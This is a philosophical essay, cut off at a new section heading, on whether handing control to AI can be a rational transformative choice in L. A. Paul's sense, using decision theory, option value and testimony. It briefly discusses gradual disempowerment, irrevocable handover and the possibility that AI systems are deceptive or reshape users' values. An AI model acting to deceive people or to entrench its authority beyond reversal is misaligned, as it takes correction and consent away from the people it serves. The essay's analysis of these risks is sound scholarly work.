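# Can It Be Rational to Cede Control to AI? Replies to the Problem of Transformative Choice

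## The problem of transformative choice, and why ceding control to AI may be a case of it

A choice is transformative if the chooser expects at least one option to teach them what an experience is like, which they could learn only by having it, and to deeply change what they value. Having a first child is the standard example; emigrating and joining the army are others. The philosopher L. A. Paul gave the idea its name and present form in *Transformative Experience* (2014), where she argued that people cannot make such choices rationally in the way they usually think they do.

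Ceding control to AI may be a choice of this kind. People can let AI systems make more decisions for them as the systems become more capable, and could eventually give them lasting authority over how a society runs. AI executives already disagree publicly about whether people should cede control, as Mills reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026). But Paul's cases are mostly personal, and Ji's *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) extends Paul's argument only to decisions that people make under AI's influence. Applying the argument to handing over the decisions themselves is a further inference, which holds only if a handover fits the definition of a transformative choice.

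### Expected utility and what it needs

Decision theory studies how to choose well when one does not know what will happen. Its usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a diner is choosing between steak and seafood. The steak is reliably decent, and the diner values a decent steak at 6. The seafood has about an even chance of being delicious, which would be worth 10 to the diner, or chewy, which would be worth 0.

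- Steak: 1 × 6 = 6
- Seafood: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

The steak scores higher, so the diner should order it. In a better restaurant, where the chance of a delicious plate is 0.7, the seafood scores 7 and the diner should order that instead. A diner who doesn't know the chances can still use maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad (the steak), or maximax, which picks the option whose best outcome is best (the seafood). The diner can apply either rule without probabilities, but still has to assign values to the outcomes.

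Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, uses a restaurant example like this one but then changes the menu. A visitor to Australia must choose between marmalade and Vegemite, having never tasted Vegemite or anything like it. Some people love it and some find it disgusting. The visitor can list both outcomes in the table but can't assign either a value, because the words "delicious" and "disgusting" don't tell them how good or bad the taste would be. This hardly matters for toast, and one can try Vegemite for fun, but Paul claims that some of the largest decisions in life are missing values in the same way.

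### Paul's argument

The argument starts from the modest premise that a person can choose rationally only if they can give the outcomes at least rough values. Paul allows the values to be approximate and the person to be ignorant of a lot, but the values must have some basis.

The next premise is that in a choice such as whether to have a child, much of what matters is subjective value, which is the value to a person of living through an outcome and depends on what that is like. Paul argues that we can't leave this out and rely only on things we can find out about, such as the cost or the wish to pass on our genes, because the subjective value may turn out so high or so low that it outweighs everything else.

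On Paul's account, people learn the subjective value of a future experience by imagining themselves in it and seeing how they respond, and they can do this only for kinds of experience they have already had. She draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which Mary, a brilliant scientist, has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour. When Mary first sees something red, she still learns what seeing red is like. Paul adds that before Mary leaves the room, she also cannot know whether red will delight or terrify her, and so cannot know what leaving is worth.

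Paul argues that having a first child is like Mary's seeing red for the first time. Babysitting or spending time with nieces is not similar enough to teach someone what it is like, and other people's descriptions do not help someone who lacks the experience needed to understand them. This is epistemic transformation, in which a person learns from an experience what it is like and could not have learned it otherwise. A person therefore cannot assign a value to being a parent before becoming one. This undermines the choice either way, because someone who stays childless after imagining parenthood and disliking it has also relied on a value they could not know.

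Her conclusion is narrower than it can sound. In a passage that Rushton quotes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Paul denies that it is impossible to decide rationally to have a child. She concludes only that people can't do so by imagining what it would be like and comparing the results.

Even if the chooser could fill in the blank, a problem would remain, because the experience may also change the values by which they would judge it. Such a deep change in what a person values is called personal transformation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of someone who cares little about sleep until an infant starts waking them every few hours. More serious changes affect careers, friendships and the person's idea of a good life. The chooser then has two sets of values, the present one and the later one, and expected utility works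 from one set without providing a way to pick between two. The chooser cannot simply appeal to higher-order values to decide between them, because, as Paul points out in a passage quoted by Public Discourse (2023), the experience may change the later self's view of those values too.

In Paul's most vivid case, Dracula offers you a single chance to become a vampire, and the change is permanent. In the version in *The Transformative Experience*, your friends and family have already become vampires and say it is fabulous, but they cannot tell you what it is like because you would have to be a vampire to understand. Paul's *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019) raises the more troubling possibility that the bite itself distorts its recipients' desires. If so, their enthusiasm may be an effect of the bite, and therefore poor evidence that a vampire's life is good.

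Critics have disputed each step of the argument. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, traces it to three assumptions: that values are real mental quantities which a chooser consults while deliberating, that subjective value is indispensable, and that a chooser can discover this value only by imagining the outcome from the inside. Many economists would reject the first, because they consider a choice rational if it fits a consistent pattern of preferences, however the chooser arrived at it. Against the third, Villiger cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, who found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This counts against the idea that new experiences are especially hard to predict, although it is also consistent with people predicting both badly.

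Another objection will matter a good deal for AI. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman suggested that someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling already knows something of what parenthood is like. Paul replied that becoming a parent may not be transformative for such a person, because the relevant transformation came earlier. This reply preserves the argument but narrows its scope, since whether an experience is transformative now depends on the person and their earlier experiences.

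### Big decisions

Edna Ullmann-Margalit had raised a similar problem earlier, in the mid-1980s essay *Opting* and in *Big Decisions* (2006). She compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but fails for the very small and the very large. Oxford University Press's *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"* (2021) explains her view with the example of planning the week's groceries, a middle-sized decision. Taking one of several identical boxes of corn flakes off the shelf is a small decision, with nothing to deliberate about.

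A big decision has four features. It transforms the chooser, changing their core beliefs and desires abruptly rather than bit by bit, as ordinary life does. It is irrevocable, because going back would be impossible or ruinous. The chooser makes it knowingly, believing that they have a real choice and that it is momentous. And they remain aware of the option they didn't take, perhaps judging how their life has gone by comparison with it. Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne to marry, is one example.

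She argues that such a decision replaces the chooser's "rationality base", the beliefs and desires by which we judge whether an action is rational. Decision theory can handle local changes of mind when the new opinions follow from the old ones plus new evidence. But a big decision changes how a person sorts and weighs experience, and nobody can calculate the result from the person's old beliefs and desires. She puts less weight than Paul on what the new life feels like and more on the change in the chooser's standards, which matters when the new life might not feel like anything special.

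### Three ways of handing decisions to AI

Task delegation lets AI decide within a bounded activity, such as driving, while people keep the power to stop it. *Delegation Rights* (2026), on AI agents that act inside a user's online accounts, says permission should be explicit, specific to a task and revocable, and warns that without effective revocation, delegation begins to resemble giving the account away. Revocable broad delegation lets AI decide across many areas of life or government while people can still take the authority back. Irrevocable handover gives AI authority that people could not take back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says the existential worry begins with this kind of handover, when people permanently lose the ways to revise objectives and rules that they keep in everyday delegation.

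Task delegation is rarely transformative. A first ride in a driverless car is new in roughly the way a first taste of Vegemite is, but few passengers come away with different core values, and they can go back to driving themselves the next day. The car's crash rate matters most, and it doesn't depend on what the ride feels like, so the table has no blank in it. Mills reports that supporters of handing more decisions to AI like to cite self-driving cars. The example is a sound argument for letting the safer driver drive, but we can learn much less from it about broader delegation, because almost everyone agrees beforehand on what a good drive is.

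Suppose a person lets an AI system choose their work, their investments, their medical treatment and, in effect, their friends, but can cancel the arrangement at any time. The experience has some precedent, since soldiers and monks live under direction, but few adults have had every large question in their lives answered for them. The case for personal transformation looks stronger. People find out what they care about partly by having to decide things, and Ji argues that AI systems that rank and recommend paths already influence which futures people come to find desirable. A person who no longer makes decisions may also stop minding that the AI makes them. For many people, handing over their own affairs this broadly is therefore plausibly transformative, even if they can revoke it.

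The right to cancel does not change that verdict. Paul observes that one can sometimes undo an action without undoing what the experience did to the person. Our delegator can take the authority back, but will decide whether to do so as a changed person. The power to revoke may also weaken over time. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) notes that even the better historical models of temporary authority, from the Roman dictatorship to modern emergency powers, have tended to expand and become normal once the conditions constraining them weakened. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that long chains of delegation may leave people with authority in name only. A society could thus move from revocable to irrevocable delegation without deciding to, a process that writers on AI call gradual disempowerment. The choice would then lack Ullmann-Margalit's third mark, since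 nobody would have made it knowingly.

An irrevocable handover meets Ullmann-Margalit's second criterion, irrevocability, by definition. It is hard to see how one person could make such a handover alone while courts and relatives can still intervene, so it is mainly something that a government or a coalition would do on behalf of everyone. Neither philosopher's definition fits such a decision well. Ullmann-Margalit expressly excluded officials' decisions that mainly affect other people, such as a statesman's decision to go to war. Subjective value, in Paul's sense, belongs to a single person, and a population has no single point of view from which to experience life under AI.

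We can still apply the test to individual members. Each might have a new kind of experience and change their values as a result, and those deciding could not know what that would be worth to themselves or anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case with this structure. Hearing parents of a deaf child must decide about a cochlear implant while the child is very young, and whichever way they decide, the grown child cannot put a value on the life they did not get. A collective handover is closer to that decision than to the choice to become a vampire. It is plausibly transformative, but only in this derived sense, and only if it changes people's lives or values enough.

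### What parenthood does not prepare us for

Anyone thinking about having a child can ask parents and read surveys, many of which, as Paul reports, find that parents with children at home are on average less satisfied with their lives. Even someone deciding whether to become a vampire could ask existing vampires. Nobody has yet lived through a broad handover of control to AI, so there is no reference class of people whose outcomes could help predict one's own. People have lived under regents, occupiers and central planners, which provides some evidence, but those rulers were human and most of their regimes ended.

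The second difference concerns who will judge the result. Having a baby changes what parents value, but nobody designs that change. AI systems' values come from their training and their developers' decisions, and *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that users who treat AI output as neutral information may unknowingly adopt those values, across whole populations. After a broad handover, AI would presumably also play a large part in the schooling and news that people use to judge whether the handover had gone well. The vampire's bite raises the same worry, except that with AI someone could choose how people's values change.

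Such influence would be hard to detect. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, counts one kind of harm only if the transcript shows both that a user took on a value from the AI and that the user later regretted or disowned it because of the AI's influence. This strict test is sensible for a study of transcripts, but it would miss users who took on a value and remained content with it, as nearly everyone might after a handover.

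Finally, a handover would bind people who did not choose it, including those who opposed it and those not yet born. Parenthood also binds a child who had no say, but children grow up and leave. If a handover were irrevocable, the people it bound would never be free of it. Paul can set moral questions aside when she discusses a couple deciding whether to have a baby, but they are much harder to set aside when the choice is whether to cede control to AI.

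### Would it feel any different?

There is a serious reason to doubt that a handover would be transformative at all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a possible future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilization. People in that future would still quarrel, fall in love and complain about the trains. Most people alive today have almost no influence over interest rates or treaties, and they seldom notice. If AI took over such decisions and made them competently, many citizens might notice the change about as much as they notice a new finance minister. On Paul's definition, there would then be no epistemic transformation. Her reply to Harman supports this doubt, because people who already know what it is like to live under powers they cannot influence have had the relevant experience.

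I think the doubt defeats the claim that any handover must be transformative in Paul's strict sense, but it is weaker against Ullmann-Margalit's version of the problem. People's values can change greatly without any moment that feels new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses love as an example. Coffee leads to dinner, and no single step transforms anyone, yet decades later the person has different projects and sees the world differently. A population under AI could change in the same way and end up judging its situation by standards its grandparents would have rejected. It also isn't obvious that people would feel nothing. Knowing that no election or revolt could ever alter the arrangement might deeply trouble the first generation, even if it meant little to the third.

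The doubt suggests that more sweeping delegation need not be more transformative. Someone who let AI run their life would probably feel the change most, even though they could cancel the arrangement, while a society that permanently gave up control of its government might feel it least. If people did not feel that second change and their values stayed the same, Paul's problem would not arise for it. The society would still face a choice under deep uncertainty and a moral question about consent.

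### What a successful reply must supply

Broad delegation to AI is harder to defend against Paul's argument than having a baby. A defender must either fill the blank in the table or give a reason for choosing that does not depend on the missing entry. They must also specify whether to judge the outcome by the values people hold now or by those they would hold after years under AI's direction. If the later values count, the defender must explain why it does not matter that AI helped to form them. For the first handover, there will also be no evidence from people who have already been through one.

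A reply must also judge refusing to cede control by the same standard. Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes choosing between a new life and one's present life from choosing between two new lives, and the AI case may well be the second kind. Keeping control over systems far more capable than their supervisors would also be a new way of living, with unknown effects on what people value. If the decision is collective, the reply also needs a reason that people who had no part in the decision could accept.

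## Choosing in order to find out, and the cost of giving up the way back

Paul offers a way to make transformative choices rationally. Someone deciding whether to have a child should ask whether they want to discover what being a parent is like and who they would become, rather than whether they would enjoy it, which they can't know. She calls this discovery "revelation" and thinks people can rationally choose it for its own sake.

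### Why Paul thinks revelation is enough

The proposal keeps the expected utility table but changes the values entered in it. The visitor to Australia cannot put a value on the taste of Vegemite but knows how much they like trying new things. If they value finding out at 3 and marmalade at 2, they can rationally choose the Vegemite, as long as they leave the taste itself out of the calculation. A prospective parent can fill in the missing value in the same way. Villiger calls the new entry revelatory value, the value of discovering what an outcome is like to live through, whether it turns out good or bad.

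The proposal also makes it rational to refuse. Paul says in her book, in a passage quoted by McQueen (2017) in *Choosing to be changed*, that people who rationally avoid a transformative experience must prefer not to discover whether their preferences would change. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) explains that someone who stays childless can choose to keep their present life and self without pretending to know what parenthood is like. They are not being obtuse, even if psychologists could show that they would have been happier as a parent. She recalls the Savage in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, who claims the right to be unhappy.

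Paul thinks such choices are rational and also authentic, in that the chooser understands that the choice may change who they are and makes it for their own reasons instead of leaving it to experts. Expert predictions can't replace this understanding. Later contentment isn't enough to justify the choice either, since people who have had a frontal lobotomy seem content, and that is no reason to have one. Someone who chooses a new life to find out what it is like acts on a preference they already have, and accepts that they cannot foresee the result.

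Paul mentions AI in the reply only in passing, as a source of unknowns for people deciding whether to build systems that could surpass us. But her proposal seems to apply fairly easily to an individual deciding whether to delegate to AI. An adult who is thinking of letting AI run their affairs can ask whether they want to find out what that is like, without having to predict whether they would like it. Someone who prefers to go on making their own mistakes can decline, even if there is good evidence that they would be happier accepting.

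### The person who has the problem

Few philosophers have accepted the proposal. Krister Bykvist and H. Orri Stefánsson argued that it fails for the only people who have Paul's problem. Bykvist (2019) restates the reasoning in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*.

Bykvist thinks almost anyone could decide whether to become a parent if a crystal ball told them exactly how happy and wealthy they would be, what would happen to their career, and how happy the child would be. The exception is a person for whom a life's value depends on its precise experiential texture, apart from whether they would find it pleasant or like it. He and Stefánsson call this person a texture fetishist. Choosing parenthood for the sake of revelation, to find out what it is like, doesn't solve the texture fetishist's problem. Because they care about how things feel,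 they need to know how it will feel to discover parenthood, which Bykvist reports felt quite different from discovering Vegemite. Their decision table is still missing a value, because they can't know how that discovery will feel until they have made it.

If discoveries resemble one another enough for us to judge a new one by the old ones, then we could judge parenthood the same way, from what we already know of sleepless nights and of devotion to someone vulnerable. We would not need to appeal to revelation. Alternatively, we may value discovery simply because we want to know, regardless of how discovering feels. Bykvist thinks people ordinarily talk about curiosity this way, but it turns revelation into a familiar sort of reason to weigh against prudence and morality, and anyone who can weigh it could already choose rationally.

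Villiger also reports that if unknown subjective value can outweigh every other consideration, as Paul holds, it can outweigh the value of finding out. If satisfying their curiosity is worth 3 to someone and the experience turns out to be worth −500, they will hardly feel that the revelation made up for it.

In her reply to Bykvist in the same journal symposium, Paul denies that it is fetishism to care what a life is like when choosing it means giving up another. A blind man who gains sight may lose much of his skill at getting around, and his relations with his wife and children may change, so it is reasonable for him to want to know what he would get in return. Paul adds that experience gives us access to other knowledge. Until a parent knows what it is like to love their own child, they can't know how they will respond to the sacrifices the child requires.

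Her reply makes the person with the problem seem far more ordinary than Bykvist's label suggests, but it doesn't explain how that person could know what a discovery is worth before making it, so the main objection stands. It is probably best to accept Bykvist's account of curiosity and treat revelation as one reason among others. Paul then no longer has a general solution, but people who want to know what a new life is like still have a reason to try it, even if they can't predict whether they will like it. How much that reason can justify depends on what else is at stake. Bykvist agrees that curiosity is reason enough to taste a durian, a pungent fruit, in safe surroundings, but he thinks going to war out of curiosity would usually sound "frivolous and self-absorbed".

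### Two unknown lives

Revelation works best for comparing something new with something familiar. Agnes Callard, whose own theory explains how people can rationally aspire to values they do not yet fully grasp, objects that revelation provides no way to value one discovery above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this to choices in which both options are transformative. Someone choosing between joining the army and entering a monastery would discover a new life either way, so wanting to discover one is no reason to prefer either option.

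Paul acknowledges such choices and says that the person must choose to discover one kind of life over another. She takes up a suggestion by John McCoy and Tomer Ullman that these decisions are agonizing because each option permanently rules out possible selves before the chooser can see what those selves would have been. This may well explain the agony, but it doesn't help anyone rank the options.

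Callard's objection matters for AI because people would discover a new way of living whether they ceded control or kept it. But if the handover is irrevocable, only a society that keeps control for now can find out what both are like. Anyone who values discovery therefore has some reason to keep control for now. This doesn't tell us which life is better, and it wouldn't help someone like Dracula's guest, who will never get a second offer. But it suggests that even on Paul's terms we should care whether we can go back.

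### Curiosity and other people

Suppose a pregnant woman says she decided to have a child to find out what it would be like. McQueen thinks we should expect more than that, perhaps that she wanted to love and care for someone. A husband would be just as dissatisfied to hear that his wife had married him to find out what it would be like. McQueen gives curiosity a small role in such decisions. His own account relies on a person's existing values, and he would let curiosity break a tie when those values support both options equally. But people affected by a choice can reasonably ask for reasons that take account of them, and the chooser's curiosity isn't a reason of that kind.

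The objection is strongest when the choice is mainly about someone else's life. McQueen cites Shupe's criticism of Paul's treatment of cochlear implants. Parents who decide by asking how much they value revelation overlook the most important question, which is what the implant will be like for the child.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul might respond that this is a moral objection and would apply equally to a choice made from self-interest. In her reply to Bykvist, she agrees that moral values should help determine who we become, and claims only that they do not settle many personal choices. That is plausible for a couple deciding whether to have a baby, but a collective handover to AI raises moral questions from the start, because some people would be deciding how everyone else must live. If officials gave AI lasting authority out of curiosity about what would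 happen, they could not justify the decision to citizens who did not share that curiosity.

Respect for revelation may even count against those officials. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi argues that we have a moral duty not to interfere when other people choose transformative experiences in order to discover who they will become. He is writing about personal choices, but applied to AI, his argument would protect an adult who wants to hand over their own affairs, and it seems it should also protect a neighbour who doesn't. Imposing a handover on both would take away the neighbour's choice.

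### Option value

The economics of irreversible decisions helps explain what people lose when they give up the way back. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness area when nobody yet knows how much it will be worth untouched. A society that preserves the land can still develop it later, but it can't undo development. If the society expects to learn more, preservation has extra value because it lets people act on what they learn. This is option value, which Arrow and Fisher called "quasi-option value". Even a risk-neutral planner, who cares only about the average result, should count it.

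Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar conclusion using plans for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its expected value will make irreversible decisions too often, because they overlook their ability to respond to what they learn later.

The option-value argument for holding back has limits. The basic result holds for all-or-nothing decisions but is less secure when people can commit by degrees. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists had recognized, though it can fail when people are very reluctant to accept less now in return for more later. Bernanke (1980) argues in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that one should commit irreversibly only when the losses from delay would exceed the expected value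 of the information gained by waiting. The argument for holding back also assumes that the decision can wait. Pindyck (1990) observes in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that firms can usually postpone their investments, but a government whose rivals were already handing authority to AI might not believe it could wait.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a handover to AI has a 0.6 chance of being worth 100 to a society and a 0.4 chance of being worth −100, while the status quo is worth 0. If the society has to choose at once between an irrevocable handover and the status quo, the handover has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−100) = 20, which is more than 0, so the society should go ahead.

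But this is the kind of calculation Henry warned against, because it ignores ways of learning more. The society might be able to accept a loss of 10 to wait for a test that settles whether the handover would be good, and then go ahead only if it would. Or it might hand over authority on trial and keep the arrangement if it goes well. If it doesn't, the society would take the authority back and end up with a loss of 20.

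| Option | If the handover is good (0.6) | If the handover is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep the status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hand over irrevocably now | 100 | −100 | 20 |
| Wait for a conclusive test | 90 | −10 | 50 |
| Try it, and reverse it if bad | 100 | −20 | 52 |

Waiting for the test is much better than deciding now. The information is worth 40, because it removes a 0.4 chance of losing 100, and the society gives up only 10 to get it. The trial is slightly better still, because the society loses nothing extra if the handover goes well. The test would be the better choice if reversing the handover meant losing more than 25.

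Paul's argument changes this comparison. If people can learn what life under AI is worth to them only by living through it, no test can settle the matter in advance. A society that waits loses 10 and then faces the same gamble as before, so waiting is worth 20 − 10 = 10, which is less than deciding now. The trial is still worth 52, because people living through it learn what they need to know. So when people can learn only from experience, a trial they can undo is still a good idea, but waiting for more information is not.

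In practice, waiting would be of some use. AI systems might prove unreliable or deceptive, and engineers can investigate those dangers before anyone lives under AI's authority. The harder a trial would be to reverse, the more of this testing a society should do first.

Paul could also object to the figures of 100 and −100, since she denies that people can assign such values before the experience. But the case for preferring a trial to an irrevocable handover does not depend on them. Both options give the same result if the new arrangement turns out well, because the society keeps it. If it turns out badly, the society does better if it can leave, as long as going back is less bad than staying. In the example, this holds if the society loses less than 100 by reversing the change. We need the numbers, or something to replace them, only to decide whether to leave the status quo at all. Curiosity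 can help with that decision by giving people a reason to run a trial whose value they cannot calculate.

The comparison assumes that people could take the authority back in practice, and that those who had lived under AI would still recognize a bad result. Both assumptions are open to doubt, and the trial loses its advantage to the extent that either is false.

It also assumes that a trial brings the same benefits as a permanent arrangement, but sometimes the benefits depend on permanence. A marriage that either partner could leave on a whim might not give them the security they married for. Similarly, two rival states might agree to put their weapons under the control of a shared AI system only if neither could later withdraw. That would be a serious argument for an irrevocable handover, but it would be based on the value of peace, not on the wish to find out what life under AI is like.

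### What the wish to find out can justify

Paul remarks that when a new experience is easy to undo, we can try it just to see, and move on if we don't like it. Ullmann-Margalit thought that people facing big decisions could act reasonably by making the change more gradual and keeping a way out, as a couple does by living together before they marry. Together, these remarks suggest making delegation to AI as easy to undo as possible. Someone might let an AI system run their finances and working life for a year, with the authority lapsing at the end unless they renew it. A group of volunteers might let one manage their shared affairs on similar terms. Wanting to know what it is like would be a respectable reason for them to try it, because they would bear most of any harm themselves and could act on what they learned.

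After an irrevocable handover, people would still discover what life under AI is like, but they could no longer use what they learned to decide whether to continue. Paul might answer that this doesn't matter if they chose revelation for its own sake. Rushton quotes a passage from her book in which she writes that even choices that bring hardship "are not without revelation". But part of the revelation she describes there comes from managing the consequences of one's choices, and people who had permanently given up control would have lost much of their power to do so.

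Even someone who wanted only to find out would have little reason to insist on an irrevocable handover. They could learn almost as much from a long trial. The main exception is what it is like to have no way back, and curiosity about that is not a reason they could offer to everyone else who would have to live without one.

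## Relying on the reports of people who have been through it

People who have had a transformative experience can say whether it was good, even though they can't convey what it was like. Several of Paul's critics think this is enough to fill the blank in her table.

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, make the case for relying on such reports with the example of Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room. She learns from a flyer about a funfair with a "Mystery Closet", where customers have an experience so rare that almost none of them has had it before. Thousands have gone in, all of them greatly valued it, and entry is free. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it, so it would be rational for her to go in. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, uses a mysterious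 box that everyone who opens it is glad to have opened. She also imagines a horrible box that leaves people lastingly less happy, which gives others a good reason to leave it shut even if they don't know what is in it.

Both examples separate what an experience is like from how good it is. Few people know what extreme torture is like, but anyone can rationally turn down an offer of a couple of dollars to undergo it. Dougherty and colleagues add that if not knowing what an experience is like prevented rational choice, nearly all rational choice would be impossible. Accepting a first date carries some small chance of parenthood, so the decision table for the date would be missing a value too.

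Mary can rely on other people's reports even when they disagree. If half the people who eat durian quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, she should think she has an even chance of liking it. She can then rationally decline if she dislikes risk, or eat it if she enjoys a gamble. Dougherty and colleagues report that Paul agreed, in correspondence, that Mary can rationally rely on others about the closet and the durian. Paul still worries that people differ widely in how they value many transformative experiences. The dispute is then largely about how good the evidence from other people's reports is.

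### Asking people like oneself

Dougherty and colleagues admit that the evidence is often poor. In a more realistic version of their example, Mary reads in a guidebook that many people consider durian a delicacy while a minority find it disgusting. A pen pal calls it the king of fruits, and her prison guards say it is no big deal either way. Dougherty and colleagues compare her position to a puzzle by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you have to decide how confident to be that the next object will be toothpaste. Some philosophers answer with a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Dougherty and colleagues point out that this difficulty has nothing to do with transformation, since it also arises in Elga's puzzle, where nobody is transformed. That is a fair reply to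 Paul, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose on evidence like Mary's.

Sharadin (2015), in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, suggests how to learn more from such evidence. If Paul is right that the feel of parenthood can outweigh everything else, a prospective parent needs to know only whether it will be good or bad overall. That depends on the facts about parenthood and on what the person is like, and research can connect the two. For example, "supertasters", who have unusually many and sensitive taste buds, tend to dislike strong flavours, so a supertaster can predict that she won't enjoy Vegemite. Sharadin calls such regularities linking principles and thinks we already have some for parenthood. Depression in parents is linked to emotional and behavioural disorders in their children, and parents of children with these disorders report more stress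 and lower well-being. Someone who is depressed therefore has some reason to expect that having a child now would go badly. The practical advice is to ask people whose circumstances and values resemble one's own.

Knowing whether an outcome will be good or bad is less helpful for making a choice than Sharadin suggests. If life under AI and life without it would both be good in unfamiliar ways, someone choosing between them needs to know how good each would be. Sharadin also concedes that Paul's argument may still hold when a choice will very probably change the person and nobody can predict how. Sharadin doubts that many personal decisions are like this, but a first broad handover of control to AI may well be.

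People can also consult their own past. Krishnamurthy, in *We Can Make Rational Decisions to Have a Child*, imagines that Mary grew up in a pink room. Mary would have some idea of what red is like, and she could tell whether she enjoys colours of that sort. Krishnamurthy thinks most prospective parents are in a similar position. Parenthood consists of many experiences, such as caring for someone, playing with them and being angry with them, and most adults have had versions of these with other people. Approximate knowledge is enough for a rational choice. If it weren't, nobody could rationally choose chocolate ice cream, because nobody has already eaten it on that day and in that mood.

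### The childbirth statistic

Moss (2018) argues that a degree of confidence can amount to knowledge, so someone who is 40% confident of rain may know something even without knowing whether it is raining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Moss's example of childbirth to explain a condition on such knowledge. Suppose half of those who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A pregnant woman who might decline one does not know that her chance of a miraculous experience is 50%, because she would first have to rule out belonging to a group for which that figure is wrong.

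The figures below are invented to fit the example, on the assumption that a fifth of the women decline.

| Group | Births | Called miraculous | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Declined an epidural | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Had an epidural | 800 | 480 | 60% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |

The average is accurate for the thousand women together, but it is too high for one group and too low for the other.

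This objection is strong against the claim that the woman knows her chances, but weaker against the claim that she can choose rationally. To calculate expected utility, she needs only a degree of confidence that fits her evidence. If she thinks she is equally likely to decline the epidural or have it, she can average 10% and 60% and use 35%. If the same option is best at both 10% and 60%, she can choose it without averaging them or knowing which group she is in. The problem is harder when the best option changes somewhere between the two figures and she can't tell which group she belongs to, and harder still if nobody has noticed which trait divides the groups. It is easy to ask people whether they had an epidural, but the trait that determines who flourishes under AI's authority might be one that no survey has recorded.

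Harman would say that a person can still decide rationally on flawed information, since rationality depends on the evidence they have. She mentions that for too long people did not publicly discuss how common postpartum depression is, which made many women's decisions worse but not irrational. This standard is reasonable for an individual, but a government that could easily have collected better evidence before acting for millions of people has less of an excuse for relying on flawed information.

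### Why the witnesses are glad

Harman also thinks that witnesses can be reasonably glad without having good advice to give. A fourteen-year-old girl may correctly predict that if she had a baby now, she would love it and be glad she had it, but this is a bad argument for getting pregnant. Once the child exists, loving it makes it reasonable to prefer that it exists, but the girl has no such child yet. By contrast, a student who decides to study tonight because she expects to be glad of it tomorrow is reasoning soundly, because she already cares about passing the exam.

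So Harman advises asking people who have been through the experience for their reasons. A mother whose only reason is that she wouldn't otherwise have had her son gives very little evidence about whether someone else should have a child. She gives much better evidence if she can describe what she gained, what she lost and what her life might have been like without children.

Harman specifies that the people who opened the wonderful box do not seem deluded and seem to be living more fulfilling lives. Without that detail, their gladness would be no better evidence than the enthusiasm of Paul's vampires, which the bite may have caused. A listener therefore needs some evidence of how the witnesses are doing besides their own approval. Dougherty and colleagues agree that changing preferences are a real difficulty for decision theory.

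### Is it still your own choice?

Paul has another objection, which would apply even if the reports were perfectly accurate. Dougherty and colleagues quote her example of Anne, who has always thought that having a child would make her miserable, but decides to have one only because she learns that it would maximize her utility. Paul finds this bizarre. She thinks a choice this personal is authentic only if the person making it assigns the values herself, rather than borrowing them from others. Villiger explains that under this requirement, even someone who miraculously knew the exact subjective value of an outcome, without having imagined it, would not be choosing authentically.

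Dougherty and colleagues see nothing odd about Anne, who has simply learned that she was probably wrong about what would satisfy her. They think Paul confuses two senses of deliberating from one's own point of view, which can mean imagining oneself in the outcome or aiming to satisfy one's own desires. Authenticity plausibly requires people to aim to satisfy their own desires, but they can use evidence from others to do so. Mary's decision to enter the closet is still her own if she relies on strangers only to find out whether she would value what is inside.

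Villiger also reports criticisms from Campbell and Khan. Campbell thinks Paul ties authenticity too closely to knowing what an experience is like and neglects external and impersonal considerations. Khan objects that on Paul's definitions, both rational and authentic preferences require the chooser to be able to imagine the outcome. Khan's objection seems especially damaging because it implies that if Anne could not imagine parenthood, her original wish to avoid it was no more authentic than her later decision. In that case, the evidence did not replace an authentic preference with an inauthentic one. Villiger himself proposes that choosers reflect on their past and present desires and use testimony to learn how an outcome would bear on those desires. He argues that a choice made this way can be both rational and authentic, even in Paul's sense.

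Many people share Paul's feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an experiment by Oktar and Lombrozo, who asked people to choose between two possible partners. A method that participants were told was accurate rated one as the better match, but the other felt right. Participants strongly preferred the one who felt right, and they favoured intuition when they thought a choice involved authenticity. The result shows that people care how they make such decisions, but it doesn't show that relying on evidence makes a decision any less theirs.

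Paul's objection would have some force against a person who let AI run their life only because others recommended it, when doing so would serve no desire of their own. It has much less force against a collective decision. Ministers deciding for a whole population should ask for reports from people in similar situations rather than go by what they can personally imagine enjoying.

### People who already live with some of it

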